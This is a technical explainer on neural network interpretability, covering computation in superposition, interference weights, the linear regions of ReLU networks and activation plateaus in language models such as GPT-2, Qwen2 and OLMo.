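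The same recipe works less well at smaller sizes. With 10,000 coordinates and 20,000 features, the errors add up to about 0.2. In about one coordinate in ten, the error exceeds 1/3, and rounding doesn't fully remove it. Averaged over a feature's 50 coordinates, the remaining errors add an error of about 0.015 to its readout, not much less than the 0.02 before the correction.

In general, the error variance in a coordinate grows like $n/m^{1.5}$ for fixed $k$, so the layer can correct up to about $m^{1.5}$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The corrected features still overlap, so their readouts contain interference of order $\sqrt{k/m}$, but errors from earlier layers no longer carry over.

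A network of width about $n^{2/3}k^2$ can carry out a long computation with $n$ yes-or-no features at each step by alternating AND layers with correction layers. It needs two layers per step and works for all but a negligible share of the inputs that keep at most $k$ features active at every step. The limit on active features is hard to meet because ten active features produce 45 true ANDs if the network computes every pair. Shi and colleagues point out that the supporting argument is a proof sketch with draft material.

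### Computing a chosen list of ANDs

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider a single network design whose parameters can be set to compute any list of $q$ ANDs, in any order. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters need enough bits to specify which list the network computes.

For example, an ordered list of 10,000 ANDs of 1,000 features takes about 189,000 bits to specify. A single square matrix that stores all of these bits at four bits per weight must be at least 218 units wide. In general, the parameters need on the order of $q \log q$ bits, so a network with a fixed number of square matrices and a fixed precision needs at least about $\sqrt{q \log q}$ units. The bound holds for any activation function, even if the network makes mistakes on a limited share of the test inputs.

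Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this bound, with about $\sqrt{q}\,\log q$ units. Each AND on the list gets its own random set of units, called an output channel. Each active input adds 1 to every unit in the channel, and a bias of −1 leaves a signal only if both inputs are active. Because channels overlap, some units fire falsely. The network then averages over each channel, writes the results in a new compressed code, and uses biases and ReLUs to set small values to 0 and values near 1 to 1. The output is exact, so any number of these blocks can be chained without errors building up.

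This method works for inputs that appear in few of the listed ANDs. The construction assigns random codes to inputs that appear in many, much as Hänni and colleagues do. The basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing $k$ active inputs multiplies the width by about $k2^k \log n$. For ten active inputs, $k2^k$ alone is 10,240.

| Task | Guarantee | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Compute all pairs of $n$ unsuperposed features (Hänni and colleagues) | Within $\varepsilon$ for every input with at most $k$ active | $(\log n)^8/\varepsilon^2$ |
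| Compute all pairs of $n$ superposed features (Hänni and colleagues) | The same | $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms |
| Carry out a many-step computation with $n$ features per step (Hänni and colleagues) | Right for nearly all sufficiently sparse inputs | $n^{2/3}k^2$, ignoring logarithms |
| Compute any chosen list of $q$ ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | Exact, with at most two active | Between $\sqrt{q \log q}$ and $\sqrt{q}\,\log q$ |

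The results are compatible, even though a width of $\sqrt{n}$ is far below the lower bound of $\sqrt{q \log q}$. All pairs of $n$ features make $q \approx n^2/2$ ANDs, so $\sqrt{n}$ is only about $q^{1/4}$. The bound doesn't apply here because computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The readouts that later pick out particular ANDs do have to specify them, but the layer's width doesn't count the readouts' weights.

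A cutoff makes any readout with an error below 1/2 exact, so Shi and colleagues reject the explanation that the gap arises because one construction is approximate and the other exact.

### Whether training finds such solutions

These constructions don't show that ordinary training would arrive at them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network that seemed to provide an example. Its 50 hidden ReLU units had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, with values between −1 and 1. A network that computes 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower error, so its 50 units seemed to be computing more than 50 functions.

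Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and added them to its output through a residual connection. The directions overlapped slightly, so the hidden units in effect had to fit

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

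where the matrix $M$ mixes each input into the other outputs. Individual entries of $M$ are only about 0.03 in size, but each input leaks into 99 outputs, and the squares of those 99 entries add up to about 0.1.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage immediately when they continued training it without mixing. Making the entries of a random $M$ larger lowered the loss, up to a size of about 0.03.

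The clean task offers no such gain, by the same rank argument used for the storage bounds. When a single positive input is active, every hidden unit's output is proportional to that input, so a 100 × 100 table of rank at most 50 describes the network's responses. The correct table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and any table of rank at most 50 differs from it by at least 50 in total squared error. Ignoring half the features gives an error of exactly 50, so no choice of weights can do better on inputs with one active feature.

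Mixing stretches the target table in some directions and shrinks it in others, so a network can fit the 50 largest directions and lose less than before. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues also found that the units' weights lay mostly within the 50 largest directions of the mixed target. Their hand-built network based on $M$ also beat the 0.0833 baseline, but it didn't match the trained one, so they consider the mechanism only partly explained.

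In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the residual connection and switched to a fourth-power loss. In the resulting code, each feature uses 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and 10 to 12 features share each unit. A feature's weights are about 0.34 on its own units and −0.02 on the others. The units have no biases, but these small negative weights keep the other units off when a single feature is active.

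Moving one feature's hidden activations onto another feature's units tests the code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, this made the second feature the network's largest output. A network that ignored half the features would have about 28 times the trained network's fourth-power loss. A network rebuilt from just three numbers (the weight on a feature's own units, the weight on all others, and the scale of the readout) has only 1.13 times the trained network's loss.

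This is good evidence of a shared code, but the code doesn't lower the total squared error. The network's response to a single active feature is on average 0.81 times the correct value. By the same rank argument, its total squared error for single positive inputs is at least $100 - 2 \times 81 + 81^2/50 \approx 69$, compared with 50 for a network that ignores half the features. The individual errors are all small, though, which keeps the fourth-power loss low.

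Borobia and colleagues found that the loss had a similar effect in 400 small trained networks. After training with squared error, the average squared interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, even with the best linear readout. With the fourth-power loss, it was within about 0.02% of the minimum.

The many small errors would matter less if these networks had a ReLU after the readout. Elhage and colleagues had earlier trained a network with an output ReLU to compute the absolute value of each feature. According to Shi and colleagues, features shared that network's hidden units. Where one unit would have switched on an unrelated output, another pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set the negative result to zero. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent. Evidence for error correction in large language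 models is less direct, and Hänni and colleagues call the activation plateaus in GPT-2 weak evidence for it.

### Connections that exist only because features overlap

Superposition also complicates the weights between features. Suppose one layer stores feature $i$ along $w_i$, and the next layer reads its feature $j$ with weights $r_j$. The effective connection from $i$ to $j$ is the dot product $r_j \cdot w_i$. When many features share the same space, this is rarely zero, even if the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights.

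In the pentagon example, the task is to copy five features, so each feature should connect only to itself, with a weight of 1. The actual table of connections also contains twenty interference weights, ten of 0.309 and ten of −0.809. Someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that feature 2 supports feature 1 and that feature 3 suppresses it.

In a larger layer, interference weights can outnumber the real connections. Suppose 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, and each has ten real connections of strength 0.1 to features in the next layer. That makes 100,000 real connections among 100 million pairs. If the directions are random, about 160,000 interference weights also exceed 0.1 in magnitude, so most of the connections that pass a cutoff at 0.1 are spurious.

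Olah and colleagues found this kind of overlap in an earlier study of a one-layer language model. For a feature that responds to base64 (a way of writing data as text), the weights that seemed meaningful overlapped in size with those that seemed to be interference.

Interference weights can be defined in two ways. One compares each weight with the weight an ideal network would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions. The other measures how the loss changes when a weight is removed. These definitions can disagree. In the pentagon with a bias of −0.309, the weight of 0.309 between features 1 and 2 is pure interference by the first definition. But when both features have value 1, the weight offsets the bias, and removing the connection from feature 2 to feature 1 would lower feature 1's estimate from 1 to 0.691. If features are rare and their values are spread evenly between 0 and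 1, removing this connection increases the average loss.

Training the same network twice can help distinguish real weights from interference weights. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Training twice is impractical for a large model, and so is removing weights one at a time, because ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore also tried rules that need less computation, such as ranking connections by size or by average effect on the next layer. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat all of it with low confidence.

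*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested a learned ranking of weights on its own toy model with 128 × 128 connections, keeping the highest-ranked ones and setting the rest to zero. At its best, the reduced network had a lower loss than the original, so at least some of the interference weights were increasing the loss.

Which interference weights matter also depends on the biases and on which features occur together. A connection of 0.1 into a unit with a bias of −0.3 has no effect when only its source feature is active, with value 1. Four such features active together contribute 0.4 and switch the unit on. So the weights alone are not enough to work out what a layer computes. Olah and colleagues had previously avoided this problem by tracing which connections contribute to the output on a single input, but such a trace doesn't describe how the model behaves on other inputs.

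## The linear regions of trained networks and whether they carry meaning

A trace of one input through a ReLU network also holds for every other input in the same linear region, where the same units are on. A list of all the regions, with the weighted sums that apply in each, would therefore describe the network completely. But it would help explain the network only if the regions also matched something a person would call a meaning.

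### The linear map inside a region

Take a network with two ReLU layers and a linear output, where layer $l$ has weights $W_l$ and biases $b_l$. Its input $h$ can be raw data or an activation vector from an earlier layer. For a given on/off pattern, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Within the region, applying the ReLUs is the same as multiplying by these matrices, so the output is $f(h) = Ah + c$, with

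$$A = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1, \qquad c = W_3 D_2 (W_2 D_1 b_1 + b_2) + b_3.$$

Suppose we add a second layer to the earlier pair of units, $u = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $v = \text{ReLU}(y - 1)$. Its single unit computes the output, $z = \text{ReLU}(u + 2v - 2)$. At the point (3, 4), $u = 2$, $v = 3$ and $z = 6$. All three units are on, so the local map is $(x - 1) + 2(y - 1) - 2 = x + 2y - 5$, which also gives 6.

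| Units on | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $u$, $v$ and $z$ | $x > 1$, $y > 1$, $x + 2y > 5$ | $x + 2y - 5$ |
| $u$ and $z$ | $x > 3$, $y \leq 1$ | $x - 3$ |
| $v$ and $z$ | $x \leq 1$, $y > 2$ | $2y - 4$ |
| Any of the four patterns with $z$ off | Everywhere else | 0 |

Each unit contributes one linear inequality, so a region is an intersection of half-spaces. It is therefore convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Some of the inequalities are redundant. In the second row, for instance, $x > 3$ implies $u$'s condition, $x > 1$.

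The boundary of $z$ runs up the line $x = 3$ to (3, 1), bends toward (1, 2), then bends again and continues left along $y = 2$. A bent boundary can also close on itself. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network whose three first-layer units make seven regions. The boundary of its single second-layer unit is a hexagon that cuts six of those regions in two, making thirteen in total.

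### How many regions flat boundaries make

A single layer has only flat boundaries. In the plane, lines are in general position if no two are parallel and no three meet at a point, and the condition extends to higher dimensions. $N$ flat boundaries in general position cut an $m$-dimensional space into

$$R(N, m) = \binom{N}{0} + \binom{N}{1} + \dots + \binom{N}{m}$$

regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the result to Zaslavsky and note that boundaries in any other position make fewer.

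The formula follows from adding the boundaries one at a time, as in the pentagon count. The earlier boundaries cut the newest one into $R(N-1, m-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So $R(N, m) = R(N-1, m) + R(N-1, m-1)$, the same rule that builds Pascal's triangle.

Three lines in a plane make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, as they did for three features with a bias. Four planes in three dimensions make 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15, which matches the 8 + 7 from the recurrence. If there are no more boundaries than dimensions, every pattern has a region and the count is $2^N$. Four lines in a plane make at most 11 regions, so the bends in Gaines and Bi's ring example add two.

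### How depth folds boundaries

Layers can gain far more than that. Consider a layer with two units that computes

$$g(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $g$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It folds the interval in half and stretches the result back to full length. A second copy of the layer, applied to the first layer's output, has a threshold at 1/2. The first layer outputs 1/2 at both $x = 1/4$ and $x = 3/4$, so this threshold makes two boundaries in the original interval. Each further layer doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten layers with 20 units in total make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units makes at most 21 on the whole line.

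Montúfar and colleagues extend the construction to more dimensions by folding each input coordinate separately. With $m$ inputs and $L$ layers of $n \geq m$ units each, suitable weights give at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{m} \right\rfloor^{m(L-1)} R(n, m)$$

regions, a number that grows exponentially with depth. No ReLU network with $N$ units can have more than $2^N$ on/off patterns.

These counts depend on precisely chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights destroys no regions, because each region has some volume. But after ten folds the pieces are only about 0.001 wide, so the change must be very small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, and most of its linear pieces disappeared.

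### What trained networks have

Hanin and Rolnick proved that, in randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units, however they are divided into layers. Along a line, the input to a typical unit doesn't oscillate much, so it crosses the unit's threshold only a few times. They then trained networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions started at about one per unit, dipped early in training, and then recovered, never moving far from its starting value.

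Their second paper of the same year, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number of patterns over the whole input space by the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. A survey, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), gives the sharper form $(TN)^m/m!$ for $N$ units and $m$ inputs, up to a constant factor, where $T$ depends on the network's parameters. Apart from $T$, this roughly matches the formula for flat boundaries when $N$ is large. So a random deep network has, on average, about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of units.

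Recent exact counts show much the same for small trained networks. The first three rows below come from Gaines and Bi, who trained networks to sort points into three clusters. The last row comes from *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which counts only the regions inside a square.

| Trained network | Inputs | Regions counted | One layer with as many units, at most | Possible with hand-set weights, at least |
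|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 16 | 4 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 644,352 |
| Four layers of 16 | 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 42 billion |
| Four layers of 16 | 5 | 5.0 million | 8.3 million | 99 billion |
| Three layers of 32, 500 random labels | 2 | 4,229 | 4,657 | 35 million |

The theorem doesn't guarantee "surprisingly few" regions when a network has no more units than inputs, because its bound on the average number of regions is then of order $2^N$ for $N$ units. For an MNIST network with 192 units and 784 inputs, it therefore doesn't rule out a separate region for nearly every activation pattern.

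Training can also reduce the count. Qi and colleagues assigned random labels to points in the square and trained the same network on different numbers of points. The network started with about 1,150 regions. With 500 points, the count rose to about 4,200. With 10,000 points, it fell to about 41 within 100 passes through the data, and the network never formed a useful boundary between the classes. The network has only about 2,200 weights and biases, so it probably couldn't memorise that many random labels and learned only a crude fit. With 5,000 points, plain gradient descent left about twice as many regions as Adam, the usual optimiser.

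They also measured how many units a network needs to learn a given number of pieces through training. In theory, a target function with 16 linear pieces on a line needs at least 5 units in three layers, but their runs did not all succeed until the network had 144 units. For 24 pieces, no run succeeded, even with 192 units.

More regions don't necessarily make a better network. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) counts regions on a two-dimensional slice through three images from different classes. It compares ordinary classifiers with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, typically by giving two altered copies of an image similar activation vectors. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a classifier had 78,178 regions and 80% accuracy. A self-supervised network called SimCLR had 8,080 regions and 76% accuracy,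 and another called MoCo had 35,996 regions and 71% accuracy. The paper proposes region counts as an indicator of representation quality, but MoCo had over four times as many regions as SimCLR and was less accurate.

### The polytope study

Counting linear regions does not show what they represent. Black and colleagues investigated this in 2022, using the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small. They proposed that the basic unit of meaning in a network is a group of neighbouring linear regions. Two regions on either side of a boundary differ in the state of one neuron, so the network computes almost the same function in both unless that neuron has unusually large weights. A network could therefore give two inputs similar meanings by mapping them to nearby regions.

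Black and colleagues labeled each region with what they call a spline code, a string with a 1 for each unit above its threshold and a 0 for each unit below it. The string can cover several layers, so that it also records the path an activation vector takes through them. The distance between two codes is the number of positions where they differ, known as the Hamming distance.

The researchers predicted that a direction with several unrelated meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each. To find such regions, they grouped activation vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. Sharkey, one of the study's authors, says the GPT2-small vectors came from the hidden units of the MLP layers (the feed-forward part of a transformer), at six positions in each text. Most clusters in both models had a single recognisable meaning, such as one type of animal,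 DNA sequences or a particular emotional state.

Clustering the on/off codes also produced meaningful groups, even though the codes discard the size of every activation. In early layers of GPT2-small, one cluster contained "http" and "https". Later layers had clusters for groups of patients in medical trials, decimal points in numbers, and spans of time. Black and colleagues named the clusters by reading examples, and some were hard to name, such as one they labelled "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

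For comparison, Black and colleagues looked for meaningful directions in layer 4 of GPT2-small with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of shared directions with non-negative weights. Most of the 64 directions they found also appeared to have a single meaning, as did directions found the same way in InceptionV1. Individual neurons in both networks often had several meanings. Black and colleagues state in their abstract that regions can have single meanings while directions in general do not, but they never measured how often each does. Their results show that clusters are easier to interpret than neurons, but not that they are easier to interpret than well-chosen directions.

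The clusters are also weak evidence for linear regions in particular. Black and colleagues acknowledge that any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations should find clusters with single meanings, because a network treats nearby points similarly. This would be true even of a network with no flat boundaries.

### Are there more boundaries between classes?

Black and colleagues' second prediction was that if boundaries separate meanings, a path between images of different classes should cross more of them per unit of distance than a path between images of the same class. To test this, they took pairs of images in InceptionV1 and divided the Hamming distance between the two codes by the ordinary distance between the two activation vectors.

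The density was higher between classes than within them. The gap was small (the chart starts at 80% of the average density) but too consistent to be chance, with a p-value of about $10^{-46}$. The gap grew towards the output, which fits the prediction, because two photographs of dogs may share few edges and curves but will both contain fur and a dog's face. In an untrained copy of the network, density was not lower within classes.

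Hamming distance can undercount the boundary crossings on a path, since a path may cross the same bent boundary twice. In the three-unit example, the straight line from (4, 0) to (−1, 3) crosses boundaries four times, as $z$ switches off, $v$ on, $u$ off, and $z$ on again, but the codes of the two endpoints differ in only two positions. Gaines and Bi recommend instead counting the crossings on the shortest route between two regions, but that requires knowing which regions are neighbours.

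A third prediction by Black and colleagues mostly failed. Lengthening an activation vector without changing its direction can change InceptionV1's output class, in one case from cougar to cheetah, and they expected dense boundaries wherever this happened. Instead, they found a dense shell of boundaries around the origin, at about half the length of a typical activation vector. The shell appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in the untrained network. Beyond the vector's normal length, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. They concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

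### The objection that every ReLU network has regions

In the online discussion of the study, one commenter objected that any ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, even one with random weights, so the existence of regions can't explain what a network has learned. The commenter added that the case for feature directions never depended on the network being fully linear, because directions can have meanings between layers while the nonlinearities turn one set of meaningful directions into another.

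A related objection was that normalisation could easily push a feature into a different region while preserving its direction, which would favour storing meaning in directions. Transformers rescale the activation vector to a roughly fixed length each time a layer reads it, and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector.

Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable, though the authors had not thought much about it. He mainly replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. If every boundary passes through the origin, the regions are cones, and a cone is nearly the same as a direction. Regions are needed only to explain what a purely linear description leaves out, but every layer has a nonlinearity that still needs explaining.

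The study's comparison with an untrained network answers the first objection better. Both networks had linear regions, but only the trained one had extra boundaries between classes, so training affects where the boundaries go. The effect is small, so most boundaries in InceptionV1 must have some role other than separating classes, or no role.

### Too many regions, and unequal boundaries

Even if regions carry meaning, a network has too many to inspect one by one. Clustering shortens the list but puts each input in only one cluster. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day falls into a cluster for the whole combination, with no separate parts for "duck" and "sunny". If ten of 10,000 features can be active at a time, no list of clusters could cover the combinations. Sharkey called this one of the major problems to solve before regions become really useful for explaining networks. He suggested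 looking for directions among the on/off codes, so that one input could have several directions at once, but he expected the directions to interact in ways that addition wouldn't capture.

Hamming distance also counts all boundaries equally, although they differ greatly in importance. Sharkey suggested measuring a boundary's importance by how much the matrix $A$ changes across it, using the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its entries. In the three-unit example, crossing $y = 1$ at $x = 4$ changes the local weights from (1, 0) to (1, 2), a change of size 2. Crossing $x = 1$ at $y = 3$ changes them from (0, 2) to (1, 2), a change of size 1. Where $z$ is off, crossing either boundary doesn't change the output. A boundary's importance therefore varies along its length, and it has no upper limit because a unit's weights can be arbitrarily large.

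### Computing regions exactly

Finding the region around a single input is easy. One run of the network gives the on/off pattern, and multiplying the masked weight matrices gives the local map and one inequality per unit. Hanin and Rolnick also give the distance to the nearest boundary, as the smallest value over all units of

$$\frac{|\text{the unit's sum, including its bias}|}{\text{length of that sum's gradient}}.$$

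At (3, 4) in the example, the values are 2 for $u$, 3 for $v$ and $6/\sqrt5 \approx 2.7$ for $z$, so the nearest boundary is $x = 1$, at distance 2. In their MNIST networks, the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about $0.4/n$ and $1.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of units.

Listing every region takes much longer. Gaines and Bi start from one region and use a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to test whether each unit's inequality forms part of the region's edge. If it does, switching that unit on or off gives the pattern of a neighbouring region. They repeat this for each new region until they find no more. They proved that in almost every fully connected ReLU network with $m$ inputs, a region has at most $2m$ neighbours on average, however many units the network has. In their networks with five inputs and 64 units, the average was 9.8,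 so most of the 64 inequalities are redundant in a typical region.

The search is still practical only for small networks. Gaines and Bi could list every region for the last three layers of an MNIST classifier, which have eight units each and take a five-dimensional activation vector as input. For two networks with 128 units, one with 8 inputs and one that takes a 10-dimensional activation vector, they stopped at 8 million regions. By then the search had required about a billion linear programs. A single layer of 128 units can divide an eight-dimensional space into about 1.5 trillion regions. Better software can help only to a limited extent, because *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the regions is computationally hard.

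Researchers therefore often restrict the search. Qi and colleagues split a line segment wherever a first-layer unit switches, then split each piece again for the next layer, and so on. This is exact in any number of dimensions. Muthivhi and van Zyl used SplineCam to do the equivalent for two-dimensional slices. Gaines and Bi have released their own method as an open-source library, relucent. But a slice gives little information about the regions it misses, and in hundreds of dimensions it misses nearly all of them.

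### Smooth and gated functions

Exact methods require a piecewise linear activation function, such as ReLU. GPT2-small uses GELU, which is smooth, so its on/off codes show only whether each unit's input was above zero. For smooth functions, Black and colleagues use Balestriero and Baraniuk's partial assignment, which replaces each 0 or 1 in the code with a probability. The local map is then an average of the "on" and "off" maps, weighted by that probability.

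For GELU, this probability is also the factor that multiplies the input $t$. An input of 3 is 99.9% on, and an input of −1 is 16% on. The code changes continuously, so two different points rarely have the same map. The map also gives the right output only at its own point, and it doesn't give the right response to small changes in the input. At $t = 1$, the code is 0.84, but the slope of GELU is 1.08, because changing $t$ also changes the code.

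Gated units such as SwiGLU need a further change. Fixing the gate values makes the layer linear, so these values replace the on/off pattern. They can be negative or greater than 1, whereas the on/off pattern contains only 0s and 1s. For example, a SwiGLU gate with an input of 3 multiplies the unit's other weighted sum by 2.86.

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, also multiplies activations from one position by activations from another. The regions at one position therefore depend on the rest of the text, and Black and colleagues left open how to define regions in that case.

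## Stable regions in language models

Stable regions are defined by a language model's output, so they can be found without knowing which of the model's units are on. Researchers move an activation vector and measure how much the output changes. This method avoids the problems that gates and attention create for linear regions.

### The interpolation experiment

The version that Janiak and colleagues used works as follows.

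1. Run the model on prompt A and on prompt B. From each run, save the residual stream vector after the first layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Call these vectors $A$ and $B$.
2. Choose a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and compute the blend $A + \alpha(B - A)$.
3. Run prompt A again, but put the blend in place of $A$ and let the remaining layers process it.
4. Take the last layer's vector at the last token, $F$, just before the model turns it into word scores, and measure how far it has moved:

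$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A + \alpha(B - A)) - F(A)\|.$$

5. Repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and plot $d(\alpha)/d(1)$.

The curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the later layers were linear, it would be a straight line with a slope of 1. A flat start, a sharp jump and a flat end suggest two stable regions with a boundary between them.

A negative bias alone does not produce this shape. Suppose prompt A contains some yes-or-no features and prompt B contains the same number of different ones. Ignoring interference, A's features equal $1 - \alpha$ in the blend and B's equal $\alpha$. A ReLU readout with a bias of −0.3 keeps B's features at zero until $\alpha = 0.3$, but A's features start to weaken immediately. The curve is therefore almost straight, reaching 0.10 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.54 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The two-ReLU rounding function that Hänni and colleagues use for error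 correction produces plateaus below $\alpha = 1/3$ and above $2/3$, because it also returns slightly weakened features to 1.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

This line of work began with *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim report by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024). If a model corrects interference, small random changes to its activations should have little effect on its output.

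One experiment on GPT-2 small used ten-token passages of web text. The researchers took the vector at the last token after the first layer and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. They used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For vectors from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For artificial vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the predictions began to change immediately.

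Rotating a vector by 40 degrees is a large change, since it moves the tip by $2 \sin 20° = 0.68$ times the vector's length. The vectors have 768 coordinates and a typical length of about 56, so the tip moves by about 38. Superposition could explain why the model can tolerate this. A push of length 38 in a uniformly random direction changes the readout of a typical feature by only about $38/\sqrt{768} = 1.4$, whereas the same push along a single feature's direction would change that feature's readout by 38. Thresholds could remove many changes as small as 1.4.

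Heimersheim and Mendel warned that the comparison with artificial vectors might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on vectors it never normally produces. They also found that pushing an activation towards another real activation had more effect than pushing it in a random direction, but Heimersheim later became less confident in that result because of problems with the baseline.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) asked whether a plateau surrounds every plausible combination of features. They built artificial activations from the units of a sparse autoencoder, replacing each active unit with another that was active about equally often. They then moved artificial activations, real activations and random vectors towards a random activation in steps of length 0.5, and recorded the step at which the final layer's output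 had moved by 20. The surroundings were flattest for real activations, less flat for random vectors, and least flat for artificial activations. Choosing units whose directions overlapped as they do in real activations made the surroundings flatter, but still not as flat as those of real activations. Either the autoencoder's units don't match the model's features well, or a plateau requires features that plausibly occur together.

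### Training, model size and the last word

Janiak and colleagues tested newer and larger models, three from the Qwen2 family (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two from the OLMo family (1 and 7 billion). They sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. For each model, they plotted the median curve and recorded each pair's steepest slope, which does not depend on where along the path the jump occurs.

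In randomly initialised OLMo models, the curves were close to straight, so plateaus don't follow from the architecture alone. The curves became sharper during training, levelling off earlier in the smaller model than in the larger one. Larger models also had steeper jumps in both families.

Steeper jumps could mean that a model has more regions or that the boundaries between them are sharper. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues plotted flat slices of activation space through three real activations, colouring each point by how closely the model's output matched the output for each of the three. In OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly early in training. Later they formed solid patches with increasingly sharp edges, and in a few slices, existing regions appeared to have split.

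Janiak and colleagues also compared a few hand-picked pairs of prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model. Prompts with different continuations, such as "was very" and "was in", gave a curve with a jump. "A cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight curve, which they read as a sign that both prompts lie in one region. But untrained models, which have no such regions, also give nearly straight curves. Dividing by $d(1)$ hides the difference because it scales every curve to the same height, however far the output moved.

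Their evidence that regions follow meaning has another weakness. When they sorted the pairs from books by steepest slope, pairs with slopes below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different ones. One low-slope pair was "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except the final "the". After a single layer, the vector at the last token probably still represents mainly that token. The experiment also keeps the rest of prompt A in place, so later layers can use A's context whichever vector they receive. The boundaries in this test may therefore separate final words more than the meanings of whole prompts. Blending after the seventh layer, where the vector should contain more context, gave smoother curves in Qwen2-1.5B, though they still had a clear jump.

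Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and did not explain the exception. Two years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five models from other families. They rotated the vectors instead of blending them and measured the output one layer before the end, so the exception may depend on the method or on the version of Gemma.

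### Where the plateaus arise

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), whose work Finlayson and colleagues build on, traced the plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, and recorded the activations after every later layer and at the output.

The jump developed gradually, with each successive layer making the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper. Starting the blend later in the network made the plateaus less flat and the boundary less sharp, because fewer layers remained. With the number of layers between the blend and the measurement held fixed, early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones, but all of them contributed. If each of 35 layers made the middle of the curve 10% steeper, the combined effect would make the slope there 28 times as large.

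To find out which part of a layer causes the plateaus, they held one part's output at its average over the whole blend, so that it could no longer respond to $\alpha$. Holding the attention blocks' output fixed changed the curves only slightly, but doing the same to the feedforward blocks, which contain the GELU units, removed the plateaus completely.

Attention could in principle have produced plateaus too. It uses a softmax to divide its weight among earlier tokens according to their scores. With two tokens, score differences of −4, 0 and 4 give the first token 2%, 50% and 98% of the weight. Changes beyond that range have almost no effect. GPT-2 Large evidently doesn't depend on this effect for its plateaus. Finlayson and colleagues reached the same conclusion about feedforward layers in newer models, and found that some of their main results changed little when they removed nearly all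 the earlier text available to attention.

The role of normalisation is less certain. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation and got almost identical curves. But that version was an ordinary GPT-2 Large until its makers removed the normalisation and trained it further, so other parts of the network may now do what normalisation did.

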